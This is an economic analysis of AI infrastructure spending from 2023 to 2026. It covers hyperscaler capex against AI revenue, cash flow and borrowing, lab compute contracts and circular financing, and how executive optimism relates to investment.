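Analysts had expected Alphabet to spend $59 billion in 2025, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Animal Spirits Boosting Capex Plans* (2025). Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, 27% more, and its shares fell 7% after the announcement. By August it had raised the plan to about $85 billion. The extra $10 billion was roughly four times what SiliconANGLE estimated Google Cloud was earning from AI in a year. Revenue already earned can't justify an increase that large by itself, though customers' orders might. Amazon also raised its figure, to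 about $125 billion by October, according to Channel Dive.

Wall Street's forecasts missed by even more. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) notes that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow about 20%, but it grew more than 50% both times. Spending ended each year at least 25% above the forecast (1.5 / 1.2). In December 2025, analysts expected capex of $527 billion for 2026. Vanguard now estimates $777 billion, though it may count a slightly different group of companies.

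Analysts had seen the published AI sales and still expected far less spending. Either the companies already knew something that analysts didn't, or they learned it during the year. Cautious guidance may explain part of the analysts' error, since they rely heavily on what executives tell them, and executives would rather exceed a plan than fall short of one. But a company that raises its plan by $10 billion or $20 billion within a year is responding to something within months, about as fast as it can buy chips.

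### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek unsettled investors with R1, a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Training it reportedly cost under $6 million. As *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* explains, that figure covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek had reportedly spent about $1.6 billion on chips. Still, if good models needed far less computing, the hyperscalers might be building too much.

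None of the three cloud companies cut its plans. Microsoft reported earnings on 29 January and kept to its planned spending. Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan on 4 February, and Amazon said later that week that it would spend more than $100 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued that when computing gets cheaper, customers find so many new uses for it that they spend more in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

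The argument works only if use rises by more than enough to offset the computing saved on each answer. Suppose a better model halves both the computing needed for each answer and the price. With a price elasticity of 1.2, use grows 2.3-fold and total computing rises about 15%, while with an elasticity of 0.8, use grows 1.7-fold and total computing falls about 13%. Nobody had good evidence in early 2025 about which elasticity was closer to the truth, and Jassy was not a neutral judge because Amazon sells computing.

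Spending plans clearly didn't follow the stock market from week to week, but the episode is a weak test of why companies spend. AI sales didn't drop in those two weeks, so a company that based its spending on past revenue would also have kept its plans. The companies also couldn't easily have cancelled buildings under construction or chips they had already ordered. Stronger evidence is that Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans months later, when they had had time to cut back. Their executives evidently didn't share investors' fears, or had got over them.

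### Tests of what leads and what lags

The economist Clive Granger devised the standard test of whether one series leads another. Here, one would predict each quarter's capex growth from capex growth in earlier quarters, then see whether adding past AI revenue growth improves the predictions. If it does, revenue is said to "Granger-cause" capex. One would then run the test in reverse to see whether past capex growth improves predictions of revenue growth.

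A Granger causality test measures whether one series helps predict another, which doesn't show that the first caused the second. If Microsoft builds data centres because it correctly expects more AI sales, its capex will rise before the revenue does and will "Granger-cause" that revenue, even though the expected revenue caused the capex.

The data also cover too few quarters for this test. With a lag of one quarter, the ten quarterly changes leave nine observations to estimate three coefficients, and past revenue growth would need a correlation of about 0.71 with the unexplained part of capex growth to pass the usual significance test. A data centre takes far longer than one quarter to build, but including lags of up to a year would mean estimating nine coefficients from six observations, which is impossible.

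*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) has the same problem. It tests whether electricity use by Irish data centres leads Irish GDP, using about 20 quarters, and had to reduce the longest lag from eight quarters to four because there was too little data. It also multiplies its best p-value by four because it picked the best of four lags. This raises a result of 0.03, normally significant, to 0.12.

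Results can also change with the period. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applies Granger tests to IT investment and returns on the Nasdaq stock index. In the AI era, outside the suspected bubble, investment helped to predict returns. In the dot-com era, also outside the suspected bubble, the only evidence of a link was weak and ran from returns to investment. Within the suspected bubbles, the paper finds no significant link in either direction. None of these tests uses AI revenue.

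Better evidence would come from events that changed capacity for reasons unrelated to sales, or sales for reasons unrelated to capacity. In late 2023, for example, a delivery of outside computing capacity to Microsoft slipped by one quarter. If Microsoft compared AI sales in the regions that had to wait with sales elsewhere, it could estimate how much revenue new capacity brings in. A late grid connection would allow the same comparison. Outsiders can't make it because the companies don't publish AI revenue by data centre.

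Measuring the effect of revenue on spending requires unexpected changes in revenue. One could compare how far AI revenue beat forecasts on each earnings day with how much the company then raised its capex plan. This would remove much of the upward trend the two share, because forecasts already allow for it. But the cloud companies have disclosed AI revenue only occasionally, and a large new contract could raise both revenue and planned capex at once.

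ChatGPT may be the closest thing to a natural experiment so far. Its success suddenly increased the need for computing much more at Microsoft, which hosted OpenAI's models, than at Google. Microsoft's capex rose 45% in 2023 and Google's rose 2%. Some of the 43-point gap may have other causes, since Google was delaying its usual replacement of old servers. Microsoft's AI sales were still very small in 2023, so the part of the gap that ChatGPT caused must have been mostly a response to the sales Microsoft expected.

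## Paying for it from other profits and from debt

The hyperscalers paid for nearly all of the early AI build-out with cash from advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services. Even in 2025 their operating cash flow exceeded their cash capex by almost $190 billion, and they began borrowing heavily only late that year. Other profits therefore explain how the companies could spend so far ahead of AI sales, but they explain much less about when the companies spent or which of them spent most.

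### Where the cash came from

Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) adds up the five companies' operating cash flow by calendar year. It gives totals for 2020 and 2025 and enough growth rates to calculate the years between, though the 2024 figure could be off by about $20 billion. The capex row uses Vanguard's totals, which are close to the cash the companies paid.

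| Five hyperscalers, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 293 | 395 | about 490 | 603 |
| Capex | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 |
| Capex as a share of cash flow | 54% | 39% | 49% | 69% |
| Cash left after capex | 134 | 241 | about 250 | 187 |

The investment bank Jefferies puts the share at a similar 41% for 2023 and projects 92% for 2026, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). The 2025 share rises to 74% with the larger capex total of $448 billion, which includes Microsoft's finance leases.

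Very little of this cash came from AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $34 billion in AI sales in 2025. Even if all of it had been profit, it would have been less than 6% of the five companies' cash flow. Some of that sales revenue also came from the AI labs' investors.

Between 2022 and 2025, cash flow rose by $309 billion and capex by $257 billion, so growth in the older businesses could have covered the whole increase. Between 2023 and 2025, however, cash flow rose by only $208 billion, while capex rose by $262 billion. The companies made up the difference partly by returning less to shareholders. According to Goldman Sachs figures in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, share buybacks fell from about 43% of cash flow at the start of 2023 to 16%. At the early-2023 rate, buybacks and capex together would have taken 112% of cash flow in 2025.

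### Did spending follow the cash?

Capex hardly followed cash flow within the same year. Cash flow was flat in 2022 while capex rose 21%, and in 2023 cash flow jumped 35% while capex fell slightly. A one-year lag fits better, but only through 2024. Flat capex in 2023 followed flat cash flow in 2022, and the 56% rise in capex in 2024 followed the jump in cash flow in 2023. Cash flow then grew about 24% in both 2024 and 2025, while capex grew 73% in 2025 and, on Vanguard's figures, 87% in 2026.

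Amazon ran short of cash twice but cut capex only the first time. Its capex exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, and it cut capex in 2023. In 2025 its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) fell to $11.2 billion, from $38.2 billion a year earlier. Amazon kept building, and it reported free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion over the year to June 2026. The comparison isn't perfect, because in 2023 Amazon also had too many warehouses, which gave it another reason to cut.

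Oracle fits the cash explanation worst, because it had the least cash of the five and raised its capex fastest, about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, a July 2026 Reuters analysis by Murugaboopathy and Dogra, puts Oracle's capex at 47% of operating cash flow in its 2022 financial year and 174% in its 2026 financial year. Apple, by contrast, had plenty of cash but kept its capex low.

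Meta is the clearest example of a company paying for AI with other profits, because it sold almost no AI. In 2025 it generated $115.8 billion of operating cash flow, nearly all of it from advertising, and used $72.2 billion for capital spending. After returning $31.6 billion to shareholders, it had about $12 billion left.

### The move to borrowing

*Financing the AI boom* (2026), by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements, uses accounts from the Capital IQ database to compare the five hyperscalers with other American companies. The hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets, because their profits covered their investment. The paper argues that planned AI spending is now too large for their profits to cover.

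Aldasoro and colleagues note that free cash flow has recently been lower than capex, which is less alarming than it sounds. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capex, so it is lower than capex whenever capex takes more than half of operating cash flow. This was already true in 2022, when the five companies had $134 billion left after capex.

The paper also finds that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, almost 8% of their lending. The data cover every firm that the provider PitchBook classes as AI, big data or cloud technology, and the average loan was $169 million, so few of these loans can have gone directly to hyperscalers. The lenders charged about 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, almost the same as they charged other borrowers, so they apparently considered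 AI companies about equally risky.

The hyperscalers borrowed mostly through bonds. They issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, mainly with maturities of over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) note that this was more than three times the average of the previous five years. Alphabet alone raised $24.8 billion in November, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Big Tech’s $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion over the year.

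Bond issues overstate new borrowing because companies use some of the money to repay old bonds. The five companies' total debt rose from $356 billion in 2023 to an expected $433 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures reported by Fortune (2025). The $77 billion increase equals about 12% of their total capex for 2024 and 2025. Debt fell relative to annual cash flow, from 0.94 times to 0.75 times. The bank thought the companies could still have paid for their near-term capex from cash but borrowed for flexibility and cheaper capital.

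Borrowing became much more important soon afterwards. FactSet (2026) calculates that the increase in debt equalled 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Alphabet also sold shares in an $84.75 billion offering in June 2026, although nearly half of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

### Debt that stays off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without buying it. Typically, it takes a minority stake in a new company set up to own the building. That company borrows from private credit funds or insurers, builds the data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler for many years. The company uses the rent to repay the lenders, and the hyperscaler may guarantee part of the debt. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing". Meta's Hyperion project works this way, with the investment firms Blue Owl and PIMCO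 leading the financing, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026).

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and the company that owns it raises $8 billion of debt and $2 billion of equity. The hyperscaler supplies a fifth of the equity, or $0.4 billion, and leases the data centre for, say, $1 billion a year. If it had built the data centre itself, its capex would have been $10 billion. With the lease, its capex is zero, and the rent reduces its operating cash flow only once the building opens. During construction, the share of its cash flow going to capex therefore looks lower than if it were building for itself.

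FactSet estimates that in mid-2026 the five companies had about $820 billion in lease commitments not yet recorded as liabilities, more than their total debt of around $700 billion. The payments are spread over many years, up to 19 in Oracle's case, which reduces the immediate burden. The BIS annual economic report (2026) notes that the long leases often contain exit clauses, so some payments may never fall due.

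### When capex overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI fitted growth trends to quarterly figures up to March 2026 and found that the five companies' combined capex would pass their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The crossover falls between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting date of the cash flow trend, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Oracle's capex had already passed its operating cash flow and Amazon's was about to, but on these trends Alphabet and Meta wouldn't reach that point until 2027, and Microsoft not until 2028.

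Murugaboopathy and Dogra put the combined crossover in 2027. They used analysts' forecasts that capex would rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and operating cash flow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. (The article once calls the second measure free cash flow, but it must mean operating cash flow.) Adding those increases to the 2025 totals above gives capex of $950 billion and operating cash flow of $943 billion in 2027. An earlier date seems more likely, because analysts have kept underestimating capex. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

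Either date implies that the five companies as a group had enough cash for their capex through 2025. Most could also have borrowed far more. The ratings agency S&P gave Microsoft its top rating, AAA, and rated Alphabet, Amazon and Meta slightly lower, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. The exception was Oracle, whose rating S&P cut to the lowest investment-grade level in July 2026.

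### Does having cash make a company invest?

In the simplest textbook theory, Meta's advertising profits shouldn't affect how many data centres it builds. If a data centre is worth building, someone will lend Meta the money, and if it isn't, Meta should give its cash to shareholders.

Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen challenged this in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988). They argued that outside money costs a company more than its own, because lenders know less about its projects. A company short of funds will therefore invest more when its cash flow rises. They studied 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984, assuming that companies which paid almost no dividends needed all their cash. After they allowed for Tobin's q, each extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents more investment at the companies with the lowest dividends, and 23 cents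 more at those with the highest. They took the gap as a sign that the low-dividend companies had trouble raising money.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disagreed in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read the annual reports of the 49 low-dividend companies and concluded that in 85% of company-years the firm could have invested more. Investment responded most to cash flow at the companies that seemed least constrained, rising by about 70 cents per dollar, compared with 34 cents at those that probably were constrained.

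A little algebra shows how this can happen. A company with cash W invests I and raises the remaining I − W from outside. Its investment returns F(I), with diminishing returns, and outside money carries an extra cost C(I − W). The company invests until F′(I) = 1 + C′(I − W), and differentiating gives its response to an extra dollar of cash:

dI/dW = C″ / (C″ − F″)

If outside money has no extra cost, C″ is zero and the company's investment doesn't respond to extra cash, as in the textbook. But C″ is also zero if outside money costs a flat 5 cents extra per dollar. The company then invests less than it would like, yet an extra dollar of cash only replaces a dollar of borrowing. The response depends on how quickly the extra cost rises with borrowing and how quickly returns diminish, so it can't be used to measure how badly a company needs money.

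Cash flow can also rise because business is good, which is a reason to invest. Tobin's q is supposed to account for this but does so imperfectly. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that the 49 companies were too few and too similar to sort reliably, and that some of the supposedly constrained ones were in financial distress. Kaplan and Zingales answered that a dividend test would have classed Microsoft as constrained in 1997, when it held nearly $9 billion in cash.

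The hyperscalers' capex rose by $1.26 for every extra dollar of cash flow between 2023 and 2025. In the formula above, the response to cash alone can't exceed a dollar, because C″ ≥ 0 and F″ < 0. So something besides cash must have changed, most likely how much the companies expected data centres to earn. The estimate for the neediest manufacturers is 46 cents per dollar, which is probably too high for companies this rich. Even at that rate, the extra cash would account for $96 billion of the $262 billion rise in capex.

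Amazon wasn't short of money for data centres. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $101 billion to $123 billion during 2025, while its long-term debt rose by $13 billion. If Meta had lost $10 billion of advertising profit that year, it would probably have reduced payouts to shareholders before cutting construction.

Plentiful cash may still have encouraged spending in another way. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to invest it anyway, since they don't have to persuade a lender first. That could apply to the hyperscalers, but Apple's restraint shows that companies with plentiful cash don't always do this.

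### What AI revenue could have paid for

End customers paid about $81 billion for AI from 2023 to 2025, while the central estimate of AI capex is $397 billion. If all of that revenue had gone into data centres, with none spent on electricity or staff, it would have covered a fifth of the capex. That share ranges from 14% to 30%, depending on the capex series. A model in which only AI revenue can fund AI investment would therefore have left out most of the build-out.

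A modeller could make such a model fit by letting investment exceed AI revenue. Matching the central series would require investment of $8.10 per dollar of AI revenue in 2023 and $4.30 in 2025. But the 2025 ratio can't be carried forward. Annualized AI revenue in October 2026 was 4.2 times its level a year earlier, and at $4.30 per dollar, growth on that scale would imply AI capex of about $1.1 trillion in 2026. Vanguard's total for the year, including non-AI spending, is $777 billion. Models such as GATE avoid this particular problem because they reinvest part of the whole economy's output, which includes profits from advertising and software.

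In the boom years, AI revenue affected hyperscalers' capex mainly by shaping their expectations, and very little by funding it. That may change once capex exceeds cash flow, because an extra dollar of AI revenue could then reduce what a company has to borrow or persuade lenders to offer more. Whether it also leads to more building depends on the cost of outside financing. Oracle, with its weak credit rating, might build noticeably more, while Microsoft might borrow a dollar less and build the same amount.

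## AI labs: compute spending, revenue and long-term contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $24 billion on computing in 2025 and earned less than $18 billion from customers. Investors covered the shortfall and everything else the labs spent. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales were twice its computing bill. Both labs have signed contracts for far more computing than their current sales could pay for. Since late 2025, those contracts have given cloud companies a growing reason to build data centers.

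### Why labs report so little capex

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, so its cloud bills cover the compute it used that year. Renting compute is an operating expense, so a lab can be among the world's largest users of AI chips and have almost no capex. Its compute spending is therefore the figure to compare with a hyperscaler's capex.

The comparison is still lopsided, because a buyer pays for machines at once and a renter pays over several years. Suppose $10 billion of machines rent for $3 billion a year. If a lab's annual rent rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, its cloud companies have to buy another $20 billion of machines. Their capex that year is $20 billion, while the lab's compute spending is $9 billion. But if the lab signed a five-year contract for the extra machines, it committed to $30 billion of rent, more than the machines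 cost. Annual spending makes the lab look much more cautious than it is, so the comparison should include its commitments.

### What the two labs spent

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The draft prospectus that Dina summarises gives $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which implies that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. Its spending rose 5.6-fold in 2024, threefold in 2025, and 4.3-fold in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025.

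OpenAI's figures are less certain. Microsoft billed it $17 billion in 2025, and threefold annual growth implies $5.7 billion in 2024 and $1.9 billion in 2023. Epoch AI cites press reports of $16 billion for 2025, and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year. The 2024 estimate can be checked against the capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using the average of each year's starting and ending capacity, the estimates work out to about $14 billion per gigawatt in both 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 figure is at least consistent with the 2025 one.

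| $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue | 0.7 | 3.7 | 13.1 | – |
| OpenAI: compute spending | 1.9 | 5.7 | 17 | – |
| **OpenAI: compute per dollar of revenue** | **2.7** | **1.5** | **1.3** | – |
| OpenAI: main funding announced | 10 | 6.6 | 40 | – |
| Anthropic: revenue | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 33.2 |
| Anthropic: compute spending | 0.4 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 18.8 |
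| **Anthropic: compute per dollar of revenue** | **over 4** | **6.4** | **1.6** | **0.57** |
| Anthropic: main funding announced | 6 | 5 | 17, plus up to 15 | 95 |

The 2026 figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended listing prospectus. The funding rows are rough because they show the larger investments that the labs, their investors or the press announced each year, and investors often paid in instalments. The "up to 15" is the amount Microsoft and Nvidia jointly promised in November 2025.

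### Comparing the labs with the hyperscalers

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending rose about 0.87% for each 1% rise in its revenue, and Anthropic's rose 0.44%.

| 2024 to 2025 | Elasticity | Marginal spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending, against its own revenue | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, against its own revenue | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Hyperscalers' AI capex (central), against end customers' payments | 0.68 | 3.5 |
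| Hyperscalers' total capex, against end customers' payments | 0.45 | 4.4 |

The hyperscalers' elasticity for AI capex lies between those of the two labs. Their marginal ratio is about three times the labs', but much of that difference must come from the hyperscalers paying for machines upfront. Over the two years from 2023, elasticity was about 0.75 for OpenAI and below 0.74 for Anthropic, compared with 0.80 for the hyperscalers' AI capex. OpenAI's figures depend heavily on the assumption of threefold growth, so their second decimal place is not meaningful.

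Growth trends fitted over longer periods give similar results. Epoch AI found that revenue grew tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI after each company's run rate passed $1 billion. Compute spending grew fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which gives elasticities of 0.60 and 0.90. Anthropic's is lower partly because it spent $6.40 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2024, so its sales could grow a great deal before it needed to raise spending in proportion.

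OpenAI's physical capacity grew almost exactly in proportion to its sales. Its year-end revenue run rate was close to $10 billion per gigawatt in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the elasticity of capacity with respect to run rate was about 0.98. The annual figures can't show whether sales drove capacity or capacity limited sales.

Anthropic's quarterly figures are more informative because its sales jumped in early 2026. The table is calculated from figures reported by Sacra and Dina.

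| Anthropic, $ billions | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.0 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute spending | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Elasticity from the previous quarter | – | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

Revenue more than doubled in the first quarter, while compute spending rose 15%. By the third quarter, spending was growing faster than revenue. The company seems to have underestimated demand and then increased its compute spending to catch up. Price cuts also lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but adding that back only reduces that quarter's elasticity of compute spending with respect to revenue to 1.4.

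Some of the new capacity presumably came from contracts Anthropic had signed long before. But Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which it probably would not have bought if it had foreseen the demand. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of unnamed competitors, "There are some players who are YOLO-ing." Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic's caution was likely to hurt it. Anthropic is the clearest case in these data of spending following revenue already earned, though the case covers only one lab over three quarters, after the 2023–2025 boom.

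### Customers or investors?

Anthropic's revenue covered 11% of its operating expenses in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's covered 38% in 2025, when its costs were $34 billion. Until the end of 2025, the labs therefore relied mainly on investors to pay for their computing.

Fundraising is a poor guide to how much AI labs spent on compute in any one year. Newly announced funding fell at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, yet OpenAI's compute spending tripled and Anthropic's grew even faster. Labs raise money in occasional large rounds and spend it over time, so comparing three annual totals is unlikely to show how closely funding and spending are related.

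If revenue attracted investors, an extra dollar of sales could pay for more than a dollar of computing. Revenue can't have been the attraction at the start, because Amazon began investing in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023, when the lab's annual revenue was below $0.1 billion. The link looks strong later. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation grew almost 16-fold, from $61.5 billion to $965 billion, while its revenue run rate grew more than 20-fold, from roughly $2 billion to $47 billion. Investors were therefore paying less per dollar of sales in 2026 than a year earlier, as one would expect if they were following revenue and not just getting more excited.

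Anthropic raised $65 billion in that May round, or about $1.40 for every dollar of its annual revenue run rate. If investors would have kept the same ratio of funding to sales had Anthropic been larger or smaller, each extra dollar of annual sales brought in another $1.40 of funding. This is an upper estimate, because investors were also paying for expected growth, which an extra dollar of sales wouldn't have changed much.

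Anthropic didn't spend most of the money it raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. Operating cash flow was positive in the first nine months of 2026, so customers were paying for that year's computing. The cash probably also reassured suppliers that Anthropic could honour long contracts even if its sales fell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out terms for a share sale that would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

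Lenders charge higher interest when they bear the risk that a lab can't pay. In one deal that Epoch AI describes, a company set up for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, guaranteed most of the debt. Lenders wanted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and would be repaid last. Some investors were therefore willing to lend against Anthropic's future sales without a supplier's guarantee. Epoch AI argues that revenue growth makes investors more confident about lending, and expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first ones perform as planned.

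### How a lab's forecast becomes a hyperscaler's capex

A lab has to book computing before it knows how much it will sell. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of annual revenue, needs 60 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, and wants a data centre that will open in two years. If it expects revenue to double each year, it will plan for $40 billion of revenue and $24 billion of computing a year by then. If it expects revenue to triple each year, it will plan for $90 billion of revenue and $54 billion of computing. The higher growth forecast would lead it to sign a contract more than twice as large on the same current revenue.

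When a lab signs, the cloud company adds the contract's full value to its backlog. For a five-year contract, that is $120 billion in the cautious case and $270 billion in the optimistic one. The company then orders chips and starts construction, but it books no revenue from the contract until the data centre opens. Its capex therefore rises before its revenue does, even though it is filling a signed order.

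These are the backlogs, in billions of dollars, that the four cloud companies reported with their results. They include many ordinary software and cloud contracts.

| Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | What the labs owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 298 | 625 | OpenAI: about 45% |
| Oracle (end of November) | 97 | 523 | OpenAI: about 300, according to the press |
| Amazon (AWS) | 177 | 244 | OpenAI: 38 when signed; Anthropic: not disclosed |
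| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | 93 | 240 | Anthropic: not disclosed |

The total rose from $665 billion to about $1.6 trillion in a year. OpenAI alone owed around $620 billion, which was 38% of the total and 47 times its 2025 revenue. Three cloud companies each had a full order book, but all three were relying to a large extent on OpenAI's forecast of its own sales.

Anthropic's share is harder to find. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's two largest supply deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals.

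Long-term contracts explain the growth in capex best at Oracle and much less well elsewhere. Oracle's backlog jumped from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion in August. In December it raised its capex plan for the financial year from $35 billion to about $50 billion, and its capex grew faster than any other hyperscaler's. By contrast, OpenAI signed its largest agreements with Microsoft and Amazon in October and November 2025, more than two years after Microsoft began raising its capex, and Meta raised capex by 84% that year without a similar backlog. The contracts signed in 2025 mostly affect spending in 2026 and later.

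A signed contract shifts some of the risk of overestimating computing needs from the supplier to the AI lab. According to Dina, about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus is spending that Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay for however little computing it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote. This protects Google if Anthropic slightly overestimated its needs, but not if Anthropic overestimated so badly that it can't pay.

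Sacra reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had grown to $895.4 billion by November 2026, with about half due before 2031. Customers had contractually committed to pay Anthropic only $13.8 billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed minimum payments over several years.

Anthropic had to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within a year, compared with computing spending at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter. If all of the $69.8 billion is for computing, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep computing at 58% of sales. Sacra estimates its annualized revenue at $80 billion in October, so sales would have to grow by half. They grew by more than that in most recent quarters, but further growth on that scale is far from guaranteed.

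### Amazon's money, and where it went

Between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, Amazon paid Anthropic $8 billion for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic rented much of its computing from AWS, which recorded the rent as revenue. Amazon's capex included the data centres and chips that supplied this computing. At one of these data centres, Project Rainier in Indiana, Amazon had installed its own Trainium chips with about the computing power of 500,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025.

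When other investors later bought Anthropic shares at a higher price, Amazon's stake became more valuable. In one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion paper gain, mainly on Anthropic stock, which added nothing to its operating cash flow. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to buying more than $100 billion of AWS services over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon also set up a credit facility, which Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers the computing. Anthropic may therefore make some of its future payments to Amazon with money Amazon has lent it.

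Such deals could make AI revenue look larger than it is. Anthropic spent about $10.2 billion on computing across all suppliers from 2023 to 2025, so Amazon's $8 billion investment could have paid for almost 80% of it. Outsiders don't know how much of the investment went back to AWS. But $8 billion is nearly as much as AWS's estimated AI sales for 2025, so treating those sales as proof of demand could be badly misleading.

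The same money equals only about 3% of the $268 billion Amazon spent on capex in those three years. Circular deals can substantially distort a cloud company's measured revenue while paying for very little of its buildings.

OpenAI has a milder version of the problem because some of its customers are also its investors. Cape Fear Advisors report that two of them, SoftBank and Microsoft, supplied $1.17 billion, or 9%, of its 2025 revenue. Excluding this revenue would lower the total but barely change the growth rate.

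Defenders of these deals reply that the labs use the computing they buy, and there is decent evidence for this. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. But using the computing doesn't guarantee revenue. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, more than half its computing bill, and training pays off only if customers buy the resulting models.

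Customers now pay most of Anthropic's computing costs. Investors who sell computing to Anthropic might have sustained its spending in 2024, when revenue covered less than a sixth of those costs. But they can't account for $33 billion of sales in nine months, 79% of which by the third quarter came from customers outside the top five. Some of those customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, so part of the concern about circular financing applies to them too. However, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and circular financing can't plausibly explain them all.

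## What the spending implies about expectations

The hyperscalers' spending in 2024 and 2025 makes sense if they believed that AI had made their capital about 1.4 times as productive as before the boom. Adding the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 raises that figure to 2.7. Both estimates rest on the assumption that companies invest only what they expect to earn back. Executives' public remarks and share prices also suggest high hopes for AI, but current sales and fear of rivals could explain some of this apparent optimism.

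### What executives said about AI

Listed companies discuss their results with investors on quarterly earnings calls. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, used transcripts of these calls to score how positively companies spoke about AI. For each call, they took the sentences containing terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "machine learning", subtracted the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive ones, and divided the result by the number of sentences in the whole call.

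Suppose a call has 400 sentences, and the 20 that mention AI contain 12 positive words and 4 negative ones. The score is (12 − 4)/400, or 0.02. A call of the same length with 5 AI sentences gets the same score if they contain 8 positive words and no negative ones. The score therefore mixes how favourably executives talk about AI with how much they talk about it.

Kalyani and Li call a company AI-positive in any quarter when its score is at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost 25% of listed American companies were AI-positive in the third quarter of 2025, up from nearly none in 2016. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew roughly 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the others. All the growth in listed companies' capital spending since early 2024 came from the AI-positive group, while spending by the rest fell slightly.

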